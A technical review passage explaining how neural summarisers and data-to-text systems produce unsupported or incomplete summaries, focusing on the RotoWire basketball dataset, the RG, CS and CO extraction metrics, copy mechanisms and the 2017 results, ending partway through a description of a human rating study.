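# Accuracy and completeness failures in neural summarisation, from Wiseman et al. (2017) to current language models

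## How a neural summariser writes and how a summary can fail

In automatic summarisation, a computer program writes a short text containing the most important content of a larger source. The source may be a document, such as a news article, or a table of data, such as the statistics of a basketball game. Researchers usually call summarising a table data-to-text generation. Since about 2015 most research has used neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of sources paired with human-written reference summaries. Their output is fluent, but it can contain statements that the source does not support and leave out important content. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) measured both failures on summaries of basketball games, where anyone can check a claim against the statistics.

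Summarisers are broadly either extractive or abstractive. An extractive summariser joins sentences copied from the source. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, so its summary can be shorter than any sentence in the source. Cao (2021), in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*, notes that copying mostly keeps an extractive summary consistent with its source. Abstractive systems lack this protection. A table has no sentences to copy, so a program that summarises one has to write its own.

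Before neural networks, programs that wrote text from data worked in stages. Reiter's *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* described the sequence that almost all applied systems of the 1990s followed. The program first decided which information to communicate and how to arrange it. It then planned the sentences, for example by merging "Sam has high blood pressure" and "Sam has low blood sugar" into one. Finally, it produced grammatical English, with the right plurals and verb forms. Sentence planning, in Reiter's account, doesn't change the information in the text, so a wrong number in the output would normally result from bad data or a faulty rule. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) describes these older systems as faithful to the input by design. However, their text was stilted, and every new subject required new templates.

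Researchers on document summarisation made a similar distinction. Cao describes a statistical system from 2000 that scored a candidate summary on how likely its words were to be selected from the source, how likely its length was, and how naturally its words followed one another. The system searched for the summary with the best combined score, but the formula had a separate term for each of the three.

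Wiseman and colleagues call the two parts of the job "what to say" and "how to say it", and observe that neural systems blur them. A single network, trained end to end, turns the source directly into finished text without first producing a list of selected facts that a person could inspect.

### The encoder-decoder model

The usual network of that period was the encoder-decoder, or sequence-to-sequence, model, which came from machine translation. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), one network (the encoder) reads the source a word at a time and updates a vector, a long list of numbers, after each word. A second network (the decoder) starts from the final vector and writes the output. For a table, the inputs are records instead of words. Wiseman and colleagues computed one vector for each record from its entity, type and value, as in (Russell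 Westbrook, points, 50).

A single vector of fixed length is a tight space for a long source. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that it was a bottleneck and introduced attention to get round it. With attention the encoder keeps a vector $h_j$ for every position $j$ in the source. Before the decoder writes word number $t$, the model scores each of those vectors against the decoder's current state and converts the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{tj}$ that add up to one. It then takes the weighted average:

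$$c_t = \sum_j \alpha_{tj} h_j$$

The parts of the source with the largest weights dominate this context vector $c_t$, which changes with each word the model writes. In English-to-French translation, the fixed-vector model's quality dropped sharply as sentences grew longer. An attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no such drop, even on sentences of 50 words or more.

Attention gives the decoder access to the whole source, but it does not by itself track what the output has already covered. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015), whose design the 2017 basketball models followed, notes that older translation systems often kept a record of which source words they had translated. Its remedy is to feed the result of each attention step into the next, which gives the model information about its earlier choices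 but does not guarantee that the output will cover every important item in the source.

From the context vector and its own state, the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. It picks a word, takes that word as its next input, and repeats until it produces a marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole summary $y$, given a source $x$, is therefore a product with one factor for each of its $T$ words:

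$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the words before it. Each factor depends on both the source and what the model has already written, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later word.

The simplest way to pick words, called greedy search, is to take the most probable one each time. This can miss the most probable text because greedy search can't go back and change an earlier word. Suppose the first word may be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and that the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy search picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

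Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished texts at once. At each step it extends every one of them with every word in the vocabulary, then discards all but the few most probable results. Sutskever and colleagues found that keeping just two gave most of the benefit in translation. The method is still approximate, and *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that it can even end with a less probable text than greedy search would. It also favours short outputs, which Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, attributes to the product above, because every extra word multiplies it by another number below one. A common correction divides the logarithm of the probability by the length of the text. Neither beam search nor this correction checks the text against the source, so a probable summary may still be false.

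The probabilities themselves come from training. For each source and reference summary $y$ in the training data, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the reference's probability:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

If the model gave a reference word a probability of 0.5, that word adds about 0.7 to the loss, using natural logarithms. A word given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the network to make the reference's words more probable. The loss has no separate term for whether a statement is true.

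Perplexity expresses the same quantity in a more readable form. Neubig defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so a perplexity of 7 means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely words. A model achieves low perplexity by predicting the next word in a human text well, whatever that word is.

Later models mostly replaced the one-word-at-a-time encoder with the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that a transformer can process a whole sequence in parallel. Some later models have no separate encoder. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes how a GPT language model receives the document followed by a prompt such as "TL;DR" and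 writes the summary as a continuation. The product formula still holds, with the source as the start of the text.

### Unsupported statements and missing content

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. A faithful summary can paraphrase the source or state what a reader can infer from it, so "Northport won" is faithful to a table that gives Northport the higher score. A summary is factual if what it states is true, whether or not the source contains it. A summary can have either property without the other. For example, a summary that repeats a mistake in the source is faithful but not factual.

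Maynez and colleagues call any part of a summary that the source does not support a hallucination, and they distinguish two kinds by where the material came from. Their example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One model called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it combines words and people from the article into a claim the article does not support. Another model gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is an extrinsic hallucination because the name appears nowhere in the article. The journalist's own summary and one model's summary both dated the election to 2016. That is also an extrinsic hallucination, even though the year was correct, because the article did not mention it.

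*Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) defines the terms slightly differently. It uses "intrinsic" only for content that contradicts the source, such as moving a 2020 earthquake to 2015, and "extrinsic" for facts that a reader cannot verify from the source, such as a flood that the document never mentions. The phrase about Khan is harder to classify under these definitions, because the article neither supports it nor expressly contradicts it. The broader definition of an intrinsic hallucination, as one that either contradicts or distorts the source, covers both examples.

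Maynez and colleagues report no consensus on whether a true addition is a fault. They accept additions that are true and improve the summary, and observe that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. But someone who reads the summary instead of the source cannot tell a true addition from an invented one without looking it up. How far to tolerate additions therefore depends a good deal on how often a system's additions are true.

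Omission is the opposite failure, in which the summary leaves out important source content. Completeness is the share of the important source content that the summary includes. Both definitions depend on judging what is important, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of its source. Researchers often use a reference summary in place of that judgement, though two competent writers may well select different facts.

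Accuracy can be measured as precision, the fraction of the summary's statements that the source supports. Completeness can be measured as recall, the fraction of the source's important content that appears in the summary. Either score alone is easy to inflate. Maynez and colleagues note that a document always supports its own first sentence, so a system that copied only that sentence would pass any test of support.

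A small invented game shows how the labels work. The source is a table of five records:

| Entity | Type | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Northport | points | 102 |
| Eastvale | points | 95 |
| Dana Reed | points | 31 |
| Dana Reed | rebounds | 12 |
| Lee Marsh | assists | 4 |

The summary reads: "Northport beat Eastvale 102–95. Dana Reed took 21 rebounds. The win was Northport's fourth in a row." Suppose Northport really had won its previous three games, and an editor considers the final score and Reed's 31 points essential.

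- **The final score** is correct. It is both faithful and factual.
- **Reed's 21 rebounds** contradict the table, which has 12. This is an intrinsic hallucination.
- **The fourth win in a row** is an extrinsic hallucination that happens to be true. It is factual but not faithful, since the table covers one game only.
- **Reed's 31 points** are missing, and this is the omission. Marsh's four assists are missing too, but the editor did not consider them important.

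If each sentence counts as one statement, the summary's precision is one in three, or two in three if the judge accepts true additions. If the two team scores count as separate statements, the stricter figure becomes two in four, so precision depends on how the checker divides the text. Recall is two in three because the summary includes both team scores but omits Reed's points. Correcting the rebounds would raise precision without changing recall.

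### What BLEU and ROUGE reward

The standard automatic scores instead measure how many words and word sequences a text shares with a human-written one. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes BLEU, which began as a score for translation. BLEU computes the fraction of the output's sequences of one to four words that also occur in a reference, caps credit for repetition, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Papineni and colleagues found that single-word matches best tracked whether a translation had the right content, while longer matches tracked fluency.

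*ROUGE* (2004) introduced the usual score for summaries, also called ROUGE. Its basic form measures recall, the fraction of the reference's word sequences that the summary reproduces. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Researchers commonly combine recall with precision so that a system can't raise its score simply by writing more.

Both scores measure how closely a summary's wording matches the reference, so a false sentence can score well. If the reference contains "Dana Reed took 12 rebounds", the false sentence "Dana Reed took 21 rebounds" shares four of its five words. The true sentence "Reed finished with 12 rebounds" shares only three, and fewer two-word sequences, so it scores lower on these counts. Wiseman and colleagues found BLEU unsatisfactory for longer texts because it mainly rewards fluency and gives little weight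 to whether the text captures the most important information in the data.

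## The basketball task and metrics that extract facts from text

In 2017 neural systems seemed good at writing text from data, but most of the evidence came from very short texts. The two most popular test sets were WeatherGov, which pairs weather data with local forecasts, and RoboCup, which pairs events in robot soccer matches with brief commentary. A newer and much larger set, WikiBio, pairs tables of facts from Wikipedia with one-sentence biographies. The system in *What to talk about and how?* (Mei, Bansal and Walter, 2015) raised the best BLEU score on WeatherGov from 38.4 to 61.0 and scored 70.4 on a version of BLEU customised for that dataset.

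Wiseman and colleagues found these results promising but doubted that they showed much about writing whole documents. They assembled two collections of basketball reports, RotoWire and SBNation, and compared them with the existing sets:

| | RoboCup | WeatherGov | WikiBio | RotoWire | SBNation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,900 | 22,100 | 728,000 | 4,900 | 10,900 |
| Average length in words | 5.7 | 28.7 | 26.1 | 337.1 | 805.4 |
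| Total words | 11,000 | 0.9 million | 19 million | 1.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Different words | 409 | 394 | 400,000 | 11,300 | 68,600 |
| Record types | 4 | 10 | 1,700 | 39 | 39 |
| Average records per text | 2.2 | 191 | 19.7 | 628 | 628 |

Each of the older datasets is easy in some respect. A WeatherGov forecast comes with 191 records, but all the forecasts together use only 394 different words. WikiBio has a very large vocabulary, but a system only has to turn about 20 records into a sentence. RotoWire requires a system to choose from 628 records, arrange its choices in a sensible order and stay accurate for more than 300 words.

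Reiter (2017), in *You Need to Understand your Corpora! The Weathergov Example*, argued that a rule-based program had probably written most of the WeatherGov forecasts, perhaps with some human editing. Commercial programs had produced forecasts of this type, such as "Patchy frost before 8am. Otherwise, sunny, with a high near 64", since the early 1990s. Percy Liang, who collected the dataset, agreed that this was the likely origin. A network that scores well on WeatherGov may therefore have reconstructed another program's rules rather than learned to write as human forecasters do.

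### RotoWire and SBNation

Wiseman and colleagues wanted texts that mainly convey what is in the data, because it is reasonable to judge only such texts by their fidelity to the data. They also needed many clean pairs of data and text. Reports of professional basketball games seemed to meet both needs. Many claims in these reports are also easy to check against the game statistics. For example, "Dwight Howard took 17 rebounds" can be checked against a single cell of the table, the one for his rebounds.

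Each game has two kinds of table. The box score has 24 types of record for each player, including minutes played, points, rebounds and fouls. The line score has 15 for each team, including the points in each quarter and the wins so far that season. A few of these 39 record types are names and cities instead of statistics.

Professional writers wrote the RotoWire summaries for readers who play fantasy basketball, a game in which people pick imaginary teams and score points from real players' statistics. These readers care about numbers, so the reports contain many of them, but they also contain information that isn't in the tables. One report of a game between the Atlanta Hawks and the Miami Heat gives the shooting percentages and turnovers, which are in the tables. It also says that Atlanta outscored Miami 58–26 "in the paint", the area near the basket, which no record type covers, and it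 calls the Miami players "beat-up", which no statistic could confirm. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, later reported that the box-score records support only about 60% of RotoWire content.

SBNation is noisier than RotoWire because fans wrote its articles for other fans, in very informal language and often with little reference to the statistics. The Harvard group removed tweets, photographs and every paragraph with fewer than two numbers, according to harvardnlp's *boxscore-data*, the repository through which it distributes both collections. Even after this cleaning, all the 2017 models performed so poorly on SBNation that Wiseman and colleagues concentrated on RotoWire, as most later researchers have done.

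RotoWire contains 4,853 summaries but covers fewer games, because some games have more than one summary. A cleaned version of the dataset, *rotowire-modified*, has only 3,734 examples after the removal of duplicates. The Harvard group split the original summaries at random into 3,398 for training, 727 for validation and 728 for testing, so the statistics of one game could appear in both the training and test sets. Since 2020 harvardnlp has recommended a different dataset, SportSett:Basketball, partly for this reason.

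Some of the tables were also wrong. In January 2018, after a user reported the problem, the group corrected line scores in which the two team names were swapped. The illustration in the 2017 paper seems to contain this error. Its table gives the Heat 103 points and the Hawks 95, while the report beside it has the Hawks winning 103–95. The table also swaps the two teams' win-loss records and shooting percentages. Anyone who checked the report against that table would have marked a correct score as false.

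### Turning a summary back into records

Wiseman and colleagues scored generated summaries with a second program, an extractor, that converts the text back into records. They reasoned that extracting facts from a document is much easier than writing one that conveys them accurately, so a fairly simple extractor might be reliable enough to score the output of a much less reliable generator.

The extractor splits the summary into sentences. In each sentence it finds the names of players, teams and cities from the game's tables, and it finds the numbers, including those in words. It ignores a few misleading cases such as "three-point", which describes a type of shot and not a quantity. Then it pairs every name with every number in the same sentence. From "The Atlanta Hawks defeated the Miami Heat, 103–95", it obtains four pairs if it treats each team name as one entity:

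- (Atlanta Hawks, 103)
- (Atlanta Hawks, 95)
- (Miami Heat, 103)
- (Miami Heat, 95)

A classifier now has to recognise that the first and last pairs are points totals and that the other two are nothing at all. For an entity $e$ and a value $m$, it estimates a probability for every possible record type:

$$P_\theta(k \mid e, m)$$

Here $k$ is a record type, such as points or assists, and $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. One extra label, $\epsilon$, means the name and the number are unrelated.

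The classifier is an ensemble of six neural networks. Three are convolutional networks, which detect patterns in windows of two, three or five words, such as "17 rebounds". The other three are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process the sentence word by word in both directions and can connect words that are further apart. All six receive the words of the sentence and each word's distance from the name and from the number. The networks need these distances to distinguish the four pairs, because the sentence is the same for all of them.

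Training the classifier required no hand-labelled sentences. Wiseman and colleagues took the reference summaries, formed all the name-number pairs and looked each one up in the game's tables. If a record had the same entity and value, its type became the pair's label. If none did, the label was $\epsilon$.

The difficulty is that a pair can match several records. In the game between the Hawks and the Heat, Rodney McGruder had five assists and five rebounds. If a report states that McGruder "grabbed five rebounds", the pair (McGruder, 5) matches both records, and the lookup can't determine which one the writer meant. Wiseman and colleagues therefore kept the whole set of matching types, written here as $K(e,m)$, and trained the classifier to minimise

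$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(e,m)} \log \Big( \sum_{k \in K(e,m)} P_\theta(k \mid e, m) \Big)$$

This is a latent-variable loss, meaning that the training data do not reveal the correct type. The inner sum adds up the probabilities of all the types that could be correct. If the classifier gives rebounds a probability of 0.5 and assists 0.3, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22. If the researchers had arbitrarily chosen assists as the label, the loss would have been $-\log 0.3$, about 1.20, and training would have pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer. The latent-variable loss is low whenever the classifier puts most of its probability on the matching types, however it divides that probability among them. The classifier can learn the difference between rebounds and assists from clearer cases, such as Howard's 17 rebounds and four assists.

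These automatic labels are still imperfect. A number may match a player's record by coincidence, and a writer's mistake produces a pair with no matching record, which gets the label $\epsilon$. However, the classifier labels each pair from the wording alone, without the table, so it can extract "Dana Reed took 21 rebounds" as a claim about rebounds even if Reed took 12. The method needs this ability to detect false statements.

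On RotoWire text that Wiseman and colleagues held back from training, the extractor was over 90% accurate in labelling the relations it found, but it found only about 60% of those that the tables support. A later version of the code, *Pytorch Code for the RG metric of Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, reaches about 95% accuracy and 70% recall. Its documentation also describes a fault in the original program, which can treat "The San Antonio Spurs" as two entities, "San Antonio Spurs" and "Spurs".

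### RG, CS and CO

After extraction, the metrics compare lists of records. Let $S$ be the set of records in the table, $G$ the set of unique records extracted from the generated summary, and $R$ the set extracted from the reference summary.

**Relation generation (RG)** compares the generated summary with the table. It has two parts, a precision and a count of correct records:

$$\text{RG precision} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} \qquad \text{RG count} = |G \cap S|$$

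**Content selection (CS)** compares the generated summary with the reference. Its precision is the share of the generated records that the reference also reports, and its recall is the share of the reference's records that the generated summary includes:

$$\text{CS precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|} \qquad \text{CS recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|}$$

**Content ordering (CO)** compares the order of the records in the two texts. It uses the Damerau-Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one sequence into the other, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces an item or swaps two neighbours. *pyxDamerauLevenshtein*, a software package for computing it, normalises the distance by dividing it by the length of the longer sequence. Wiseman and colleagues define CO as this normalised distance, but in their results a perfect match scores 100. The published figures are therefore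 the complement of the distance, as Puduppully, Fu and Lapata (2022), in *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning*, state explicitly. With $g$ and $r$ for the two sequences and $d$ for the number of edits,

$$\text{CO} = 1 - \frac{d(g, r)}{\max(|g|, |r|)}$$

In the invented game between Northport and Eastvale, the table has five records, A to E, and the reference summary reports A, B, C and D in that order. Suppose a system writes, "Eastvale's 95 points were no match for Northport's 102. Lee Marsh had four assists and Dana Reed took 21 rebounds." A perfect extractor would return B, A, E and X, where X is the false claim about Reed.

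| Record | In the table | Position in the reference | Position in the generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Northport, points, 102 | yes | 1 | 2 |
| B: Eastvale, points, 95 | yes | 2 | 1 |
| C: Dana Reed, points, 31 | yes | 3 | – |
| D: Dana Reed, rebounds, 12 | yes | 4 | – |
| E: Lee Marsh, assists, 4 | yes | – | 3 |
| X: Dana Reed, rebounds, 21 | no | – | 4 |

Three of the four generated records are in the table, so RG precision is 75% and the RG count is 3. Two of the four are in the reference, so CS precision is 50%. The reference also has four records, so CS recall is 50%. Turning B, A, E, X into A, B, C, D takes three edits: swapping B and A, replacing E with C, and replacing X with D. The normalised distance is therefore 3/4, and CO is 25%. If the distance did not allow swaps, it would take four edits and CO would be zero.

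RG counts Marsh's four assists as correct because they are in the table, while CS counts them as an error because the reference writer did not mention them. Puduppully and colleagues point out that CS and CO, like BLEU, measure accuracy only indirectly and assume that the reference is accurate. RG needs no reference, so it tests a summary's faithfulness more directly. CS recall comes closest to measuring completeness.

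RG precision should be read alongside the RG count. If the system had stopped after its first sentence, the extractor would have returned only B and A. RG precision and CS precision would both have risen to 100%, while the RG count would have fallen to 2 and CS recall would have stayed at 50%. CO would still have been 25%, since the text would need one swap and two insertions to match the reference. If the system had kept all four of its records but put A before B, CO would have been 50%, even though the two records it shares with the reference were in the right order. CO therefore depends on both the choice of facts and their order, so a low score alone does not show that a summary is badly arranged.

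All of these calculations assume that the extractor finds every claim. If it missed the sentence about Reed's rebounds, RG precision would rise from 75% to 100%, although the summary would be no more accurate. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, found that in practice RG caught only about 34% of wrong numbers and 39% of wrong names, and it cannot detect other kinds of error.

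Scores from different papers may also not be comparable. Wiseman and colleagues counted each unique record once, but Puduppully and colleagues included repeats. If the example summary stated Northport's 102 points twice, RG precision would stay at 75% under the original rule and rise to 80% under the later one. The choice of extractor also affects the scores. On the same generated texts, the original program gave an RG count of 42.1 and the later PyTorch version gave 39.2, with almost identical precision. For the best 2017 model, Wiseman and colleagues reported a count of about 13, while Puduppully and colleagues, using a different extractor and counting rule, reported 34 for the same model.

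### What the metrics offer over BLEU, and where they apply

Wiseman and colleagues wanted an alternative to BLEU because it favours fluency over content and gives little weight to whether a long text presents its information coherently. They accepted that human judgement would probably be necessary in the end, but it is much less convenient than an automatic score. They also thought the systems of the time made mistakes obvious enough for an automatic metric to find many of them.

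Researchers can also trace RG and CS scores to specific records. RG can list each record that failed to match the table, and CS can list each one absent from the reference, so a person can check the original sentence. A BLEU score does not identify individual mistakes. Wiseman and colleagues contrasted the extraction metrics with adversarial evaluation, then popular, in which a classifier is trained to distinguish machine-written text from human writing. Such a classifier can rate a text as unconvincing without indicating which statement is wrong.

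The same design limits where the metrics apply. Wiseman and colleagues recommended them for texts whose main purpose is to summarise information, such as basketball reports, and acknowledged that many other writing tasks are different. Even in a basketball report, the extractor can only extract a fact from a sentence that contains both a name and a number. "Northport's defence collapsed after half-time" contains no number, so it cannot affect any of the three scores, whether or not it is true. A news article has no table of records, so the method cannot be applied to it until someone decides what its records are.

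Researchers working on sports data still use all three metrics. *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation* (2025) reports them on RotoWire-FG, an enlarged and cleaned version of RotoWire. *Tree-of-Text* (Chiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended them to reports of badminton matches. Its 58 matches were too few to train an extractor, so the researchers had a large language model extract the records and compared its output with human annotations. When the prompt included several examples, the model found 77% of the annotators' records, and 94% of the records it extracted matched theirs. Without examples, it still found 77%, but only 71% of the records it extracted matched, and the score for putting records in the annotators' order fell from 71% to 27%.

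## The 2017 models and what they got wrong

Wiseman and colleagues ran several neural networks on RotoWire and compared them with a simple program that filled in eight fixed sentences. The program was more accurate than every network and reported more of the facts that human writers had chosen, but its BLEU score was less than half that of the best network.

All the networks extend one base model, an encoder-decoder with attention and an LSTM decoder. Each record's vector also includes a marker for the home or away team. Training worked through each summary in blocks of 100 words. The training signal from a word in the third block reached the encoder but not the decoder's steps in the first block. RotoWire summaries average 337 words, so training did little to directly teach the decoder to track what it had written a few paragraphs earlier.

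The published results do not include the base model on its own. Every network reported can also copy values from the table, so the results compare ways of copying but do not show how much copying itself helps.

### Copying values from the table

Without a copy mechanism, the decoder has to pick "17" from the same vocabulary as "the" and "rebounds". A copy mechanism gives it a second route to the word: it can select a record and write down that record's value. A hidden variable $z_t$ marks the route, with 1 for copying and 0 for ordinary generation. The probability of the next word is the sum over both routes, where $x$ is the table and $y_{<t}$ the text so far:

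$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} p(y_t, z_t = z \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Wiseman and colleagues tried two versions, both based on other groups' work from 2016. In the **joint copy** model, every record and every vocabulary word gets a score, and one calculation converts all the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y_t, z_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \propto \begin{cases} \text{copy}(y_t, y_{<t}, x) & z_t = 1,\ y_t \in x \\ 0 & z_t = 1,\ y_t \notin x \\ \text{gen}(y_t, y_{<t}, x) & z_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

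Here $y_t \in x$ means that the word is the value of some record in the table. The **conditional copy** model splits the decision in two. It first computes the probability of copying at all, and then a separate distribution for each route:

$$p(y_t, z_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{copy}}(y_t \mid z_t, y_{<t}, x)\; p(z_t \mid y_{<t}, x) & z_t = 1 \\ p_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid z_t, y_{<t}, x)\; p(z_t \mid y_{<t}, x) & z_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

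The probabilities in $p_{\text{copy}}$ sum to one over the records alone, whereas the joint model divides probability among the records and thousands of words that no record contains.

Suppose that, in the invented game between Northport and Eastvale, the decoder has written "Dana Reed took" and the next word should be 12, Reed's rebounds. Ignoring the other records, the record for 12 has a score of 3, the record for Reed's 31 points has a score of 1, and all the ordinary words together have a score of 16. The joint model gives 12 a probability of 3/20, or 0.15, and 31 a probability of 0.05. A conditional model that gives copying a probability of 0.2 also gives 12 an overall probability of 0.15, but within the copying step 12 has a probability of 0.75 and 31 has 0.25.

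Training pushes down a wrong option roughly in proportion to its current probability, so the same example pushes 31 down five times as hard in the conditional model as in the joint model. The joint model also has an easier way to improve, which is to lower the ordinary words' total. If that total fell from 16 to 4, the probability of 12 would rise to 0.375, but 12 would still be only three times as likely as 31. The model would have learned that a number comes next without getting better at choosing the number.

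To train the copying step directly, Wiseman and colleagues had to decide which words in the human summaries counted as copied. They used the words that matched the value of a record whose entity appeared in the same sentence. Where several records matched, they added up their probabilities:

$$p_{\text{copy}}(y_t \mid z_t, y_{<t}, x) = \sum_{r \in r(y_t)} p(r \mid z_t, y_{<t}, x)$$

The set $r(y_t)$ contains all the matching records, so some ambiguity remains, as with the extractor's loss. When the summary mentions McGruder's five rebounds, the network gets full credit even if it selects the record of the five assists.

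A copied value always appears somewhere in the table, but it may belong to a different player or team from the one in the sentence.

### Predicting the table from the text

Wiseman and colleagues also added a reconstruction loss to the joint copy model, borrowing an idea from machine translation. If the decoder's internal states hold enough information about the table, a small extra network should be able to recover records from them. Training therefore cuts the sequence of decoder states into blocks of up to 100 words and makes $K$ predictions from each block $b_i$, where each prediction is a guess at one record's entity, value and type:

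$$\text{loss}(b_i) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{r \in x} \log p_k(r \mid b_i)$$

The original paper prints a minimum in place of the maximum, but it describes the loss as making the *most* probable record more probable, which requires the maximum.

With $K = 3$, a 337-word summary has four blocks and so twelve predictions, for a table of 628 records. The loss is computed on whichever records are easiest to predict, important or not, and the three predictions from a block may all be of the same record. A further variant makes this more likely by penalising the total variation distance between the three predictions, a measure of how much they differ. Wiseman and colleagues found the penalty helpful and suggested that three records might be more than one block can support. They also tried rewarding predictions that differed.

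The reconstruction loss applies only during training. When the network writes a new summary, nothing compares the text with the table.

### The eight-sentence template

The template program opens with a sentence about the two teams, followed by one sentence for each of the game's six highest scorers. Each player's sentence gives his points, then the shots he made and attempted from the field, from three-point range and from the free-throw line, and finally his rebounds. Wiseman and colleagues adapted the wording from sentences in the training set.

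The template's last sentence is the same after every game, apart from the names of the two teams that played. It says that one team will play next at home against the Dallas Mavericks and that the other will travel to play the Bulls. The table has no information about future games, so this is an extrinsic hallucination, and it will nearly always be false. The extraction metrics don't cover the sentence because it contains no numbers, so the template's near-perfect precision applies only to its other seven sentences.

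### Scores on RotoWire

On SBNation, the best network had a perplexity of 33.34 and a BLEU score of only 1.78. These are the results that Wiseman and colleagues published for the RotoWire test games:

| System | RG precision | RG count | CS precision | CS recall | CO | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.30% | 49.61 | 18.50% | 64.70% | 8.04% | – | 6.78 |
| Joint copy + reconstruction | 61.23% | 11.02 | 21.56% | 26.45% | 9.06% | 7.47 | 10.88 |
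| Joint copy + reconstruction + distance penalty | 60.27% | 9.18 | 23.11% | 23.69% | 8.48% | 7.42 | 12.96 |
| Conditional copy | 71.82% | 12.82 | 22.17% | 27.16% | 8.68% | 7.67 | 14.49 |

The system with the distance penalty used greedy search, and the other two networks used beam search with five unfinished texts.

More than a quarter of the facts that the extractor found in the best network's summaries did not match the table. The extractor makes mistakes too, so the score for human-written summaries is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. On the development games, which the researchers used to compare versions of their models, human summaries had an RG precision of 91.77%.

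Much of the template's apparent lead in completeness, a CS recall of 64.70%, comes from listing so many facts. Its six player sentences contain eight numbers each, and those 48 numbers make up nearly the whole RG count. Dividing the published averages gives rough figures for a typical game, in which the human writer's summary yields about 14 records. The template produces about 50 records and matches nine of those 14, while the conditional copy model produces about 18 and matches four.

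The network had higher CS precision, meaning that a slightly larger share of its facts matched the human writer's choices. If the template had stopped after 18 facts with the same success rate, it would have matched only about three. This estimate is a little low, because a sensible editor shortening the template would keep the points and drop the free throws, which would raise the success rate. Length therefore explains a good part of the template's lead, but probably not all of it.

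A reader might reasonably prefer either summary. The template's would be more complete and far more reliable, but it would be mostly shooting figures that a human writer would leave out.

The ordering scores are hard to interpret because the development and test games rank the template differently. On the development games the template scored 12.2% for CO and every network scored below 10%, and Wiseman and colleagues concluded that the networks needed better long-term ordering. On the test games the template fell to 8.04%, below all three networks, although its content selection scores barely changed.

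#### What perplexity and BLEU missed

The development results make the weakness of the older measures clearer, because they include the joint copy model without the reconstruction loss:

| Network | Perplexity | RG precision, greedy search | RG precision, beam search | BLEU, greedy search | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint copy | 7.46 | 47.55% | 47.00% | 10.41 | 10.23 |
| Joint copy + reconstruction | 7.25 | 57.81% | 62.11% | 10.00 | 10.85 |
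| Joint copy + reconstruction + distance penalty | 7.22 | 60.69% | 57.51% | 12.78 | 12.04 |
| Conditional copy | 7.44 | 68.94% | 71.07% | 13.31 | 14.46 |

Joint copy and conditional copy have almost the same perplexity, 7.46 and 7.44, but their RG precision, the percentage of extracted facts that are correct, differs widely. With beam search, it is 47% for joint copy and 71% for conditional copy. A researcher who chose the model with the best perplexity would have picked one with an RG precision of about 60% over one with about 70%.

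Perplexity is an average over every word, and most words in a basketball report are not statistics, so a network can be much worse at predicting the numbers and still have only slightly higher perplexity. Suppose a 337-word summary contains 20 numbers, and one network gives each of them half the probability that a better network does. If the two networks predict all the other words equally well and the better one has a perplexity of 7.22, the worse one has a perplexity of about 7.52.

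BLEU was somewhat better for comparing the networks with one another. Conditional copy had the highest BLEU and the highest RG precision, and Wiseman and colleagues thought its greater accuracy might have caused the higher BLEU. But the relationship is loose. With greedy search, adding the reconstruction loss raised the joint model's precision by ten percentage points, while its BLEU fell slightly. The template had by far the lowest BLEU because its stock sentences share few phrases with a journalist's. Wiseman and colleagues saw no correlation between BLEU and the scores for content selection and ordering.

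Beam search affected the number of facts in the networks' summaries more than the quality of their selection. For conditional copy, it raised the RG count from 9.09 to 12.61 and CS recall from 22.94% to 27.27%. CS precision fell from 25.15% to 21.90%, so the additional facts were often ones the human writer had left out.

### What human raters found

The extraction metrics were new, so Wiseman and colleagues ran two studies to check them against the judgements of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, raters saw a game's box score and line score with randomly chosen sentences from the summaries. They counted how many facts in each sentence the tables supported and how many the tables contradicted. The study covered 20 games, with 20 sentences per game.

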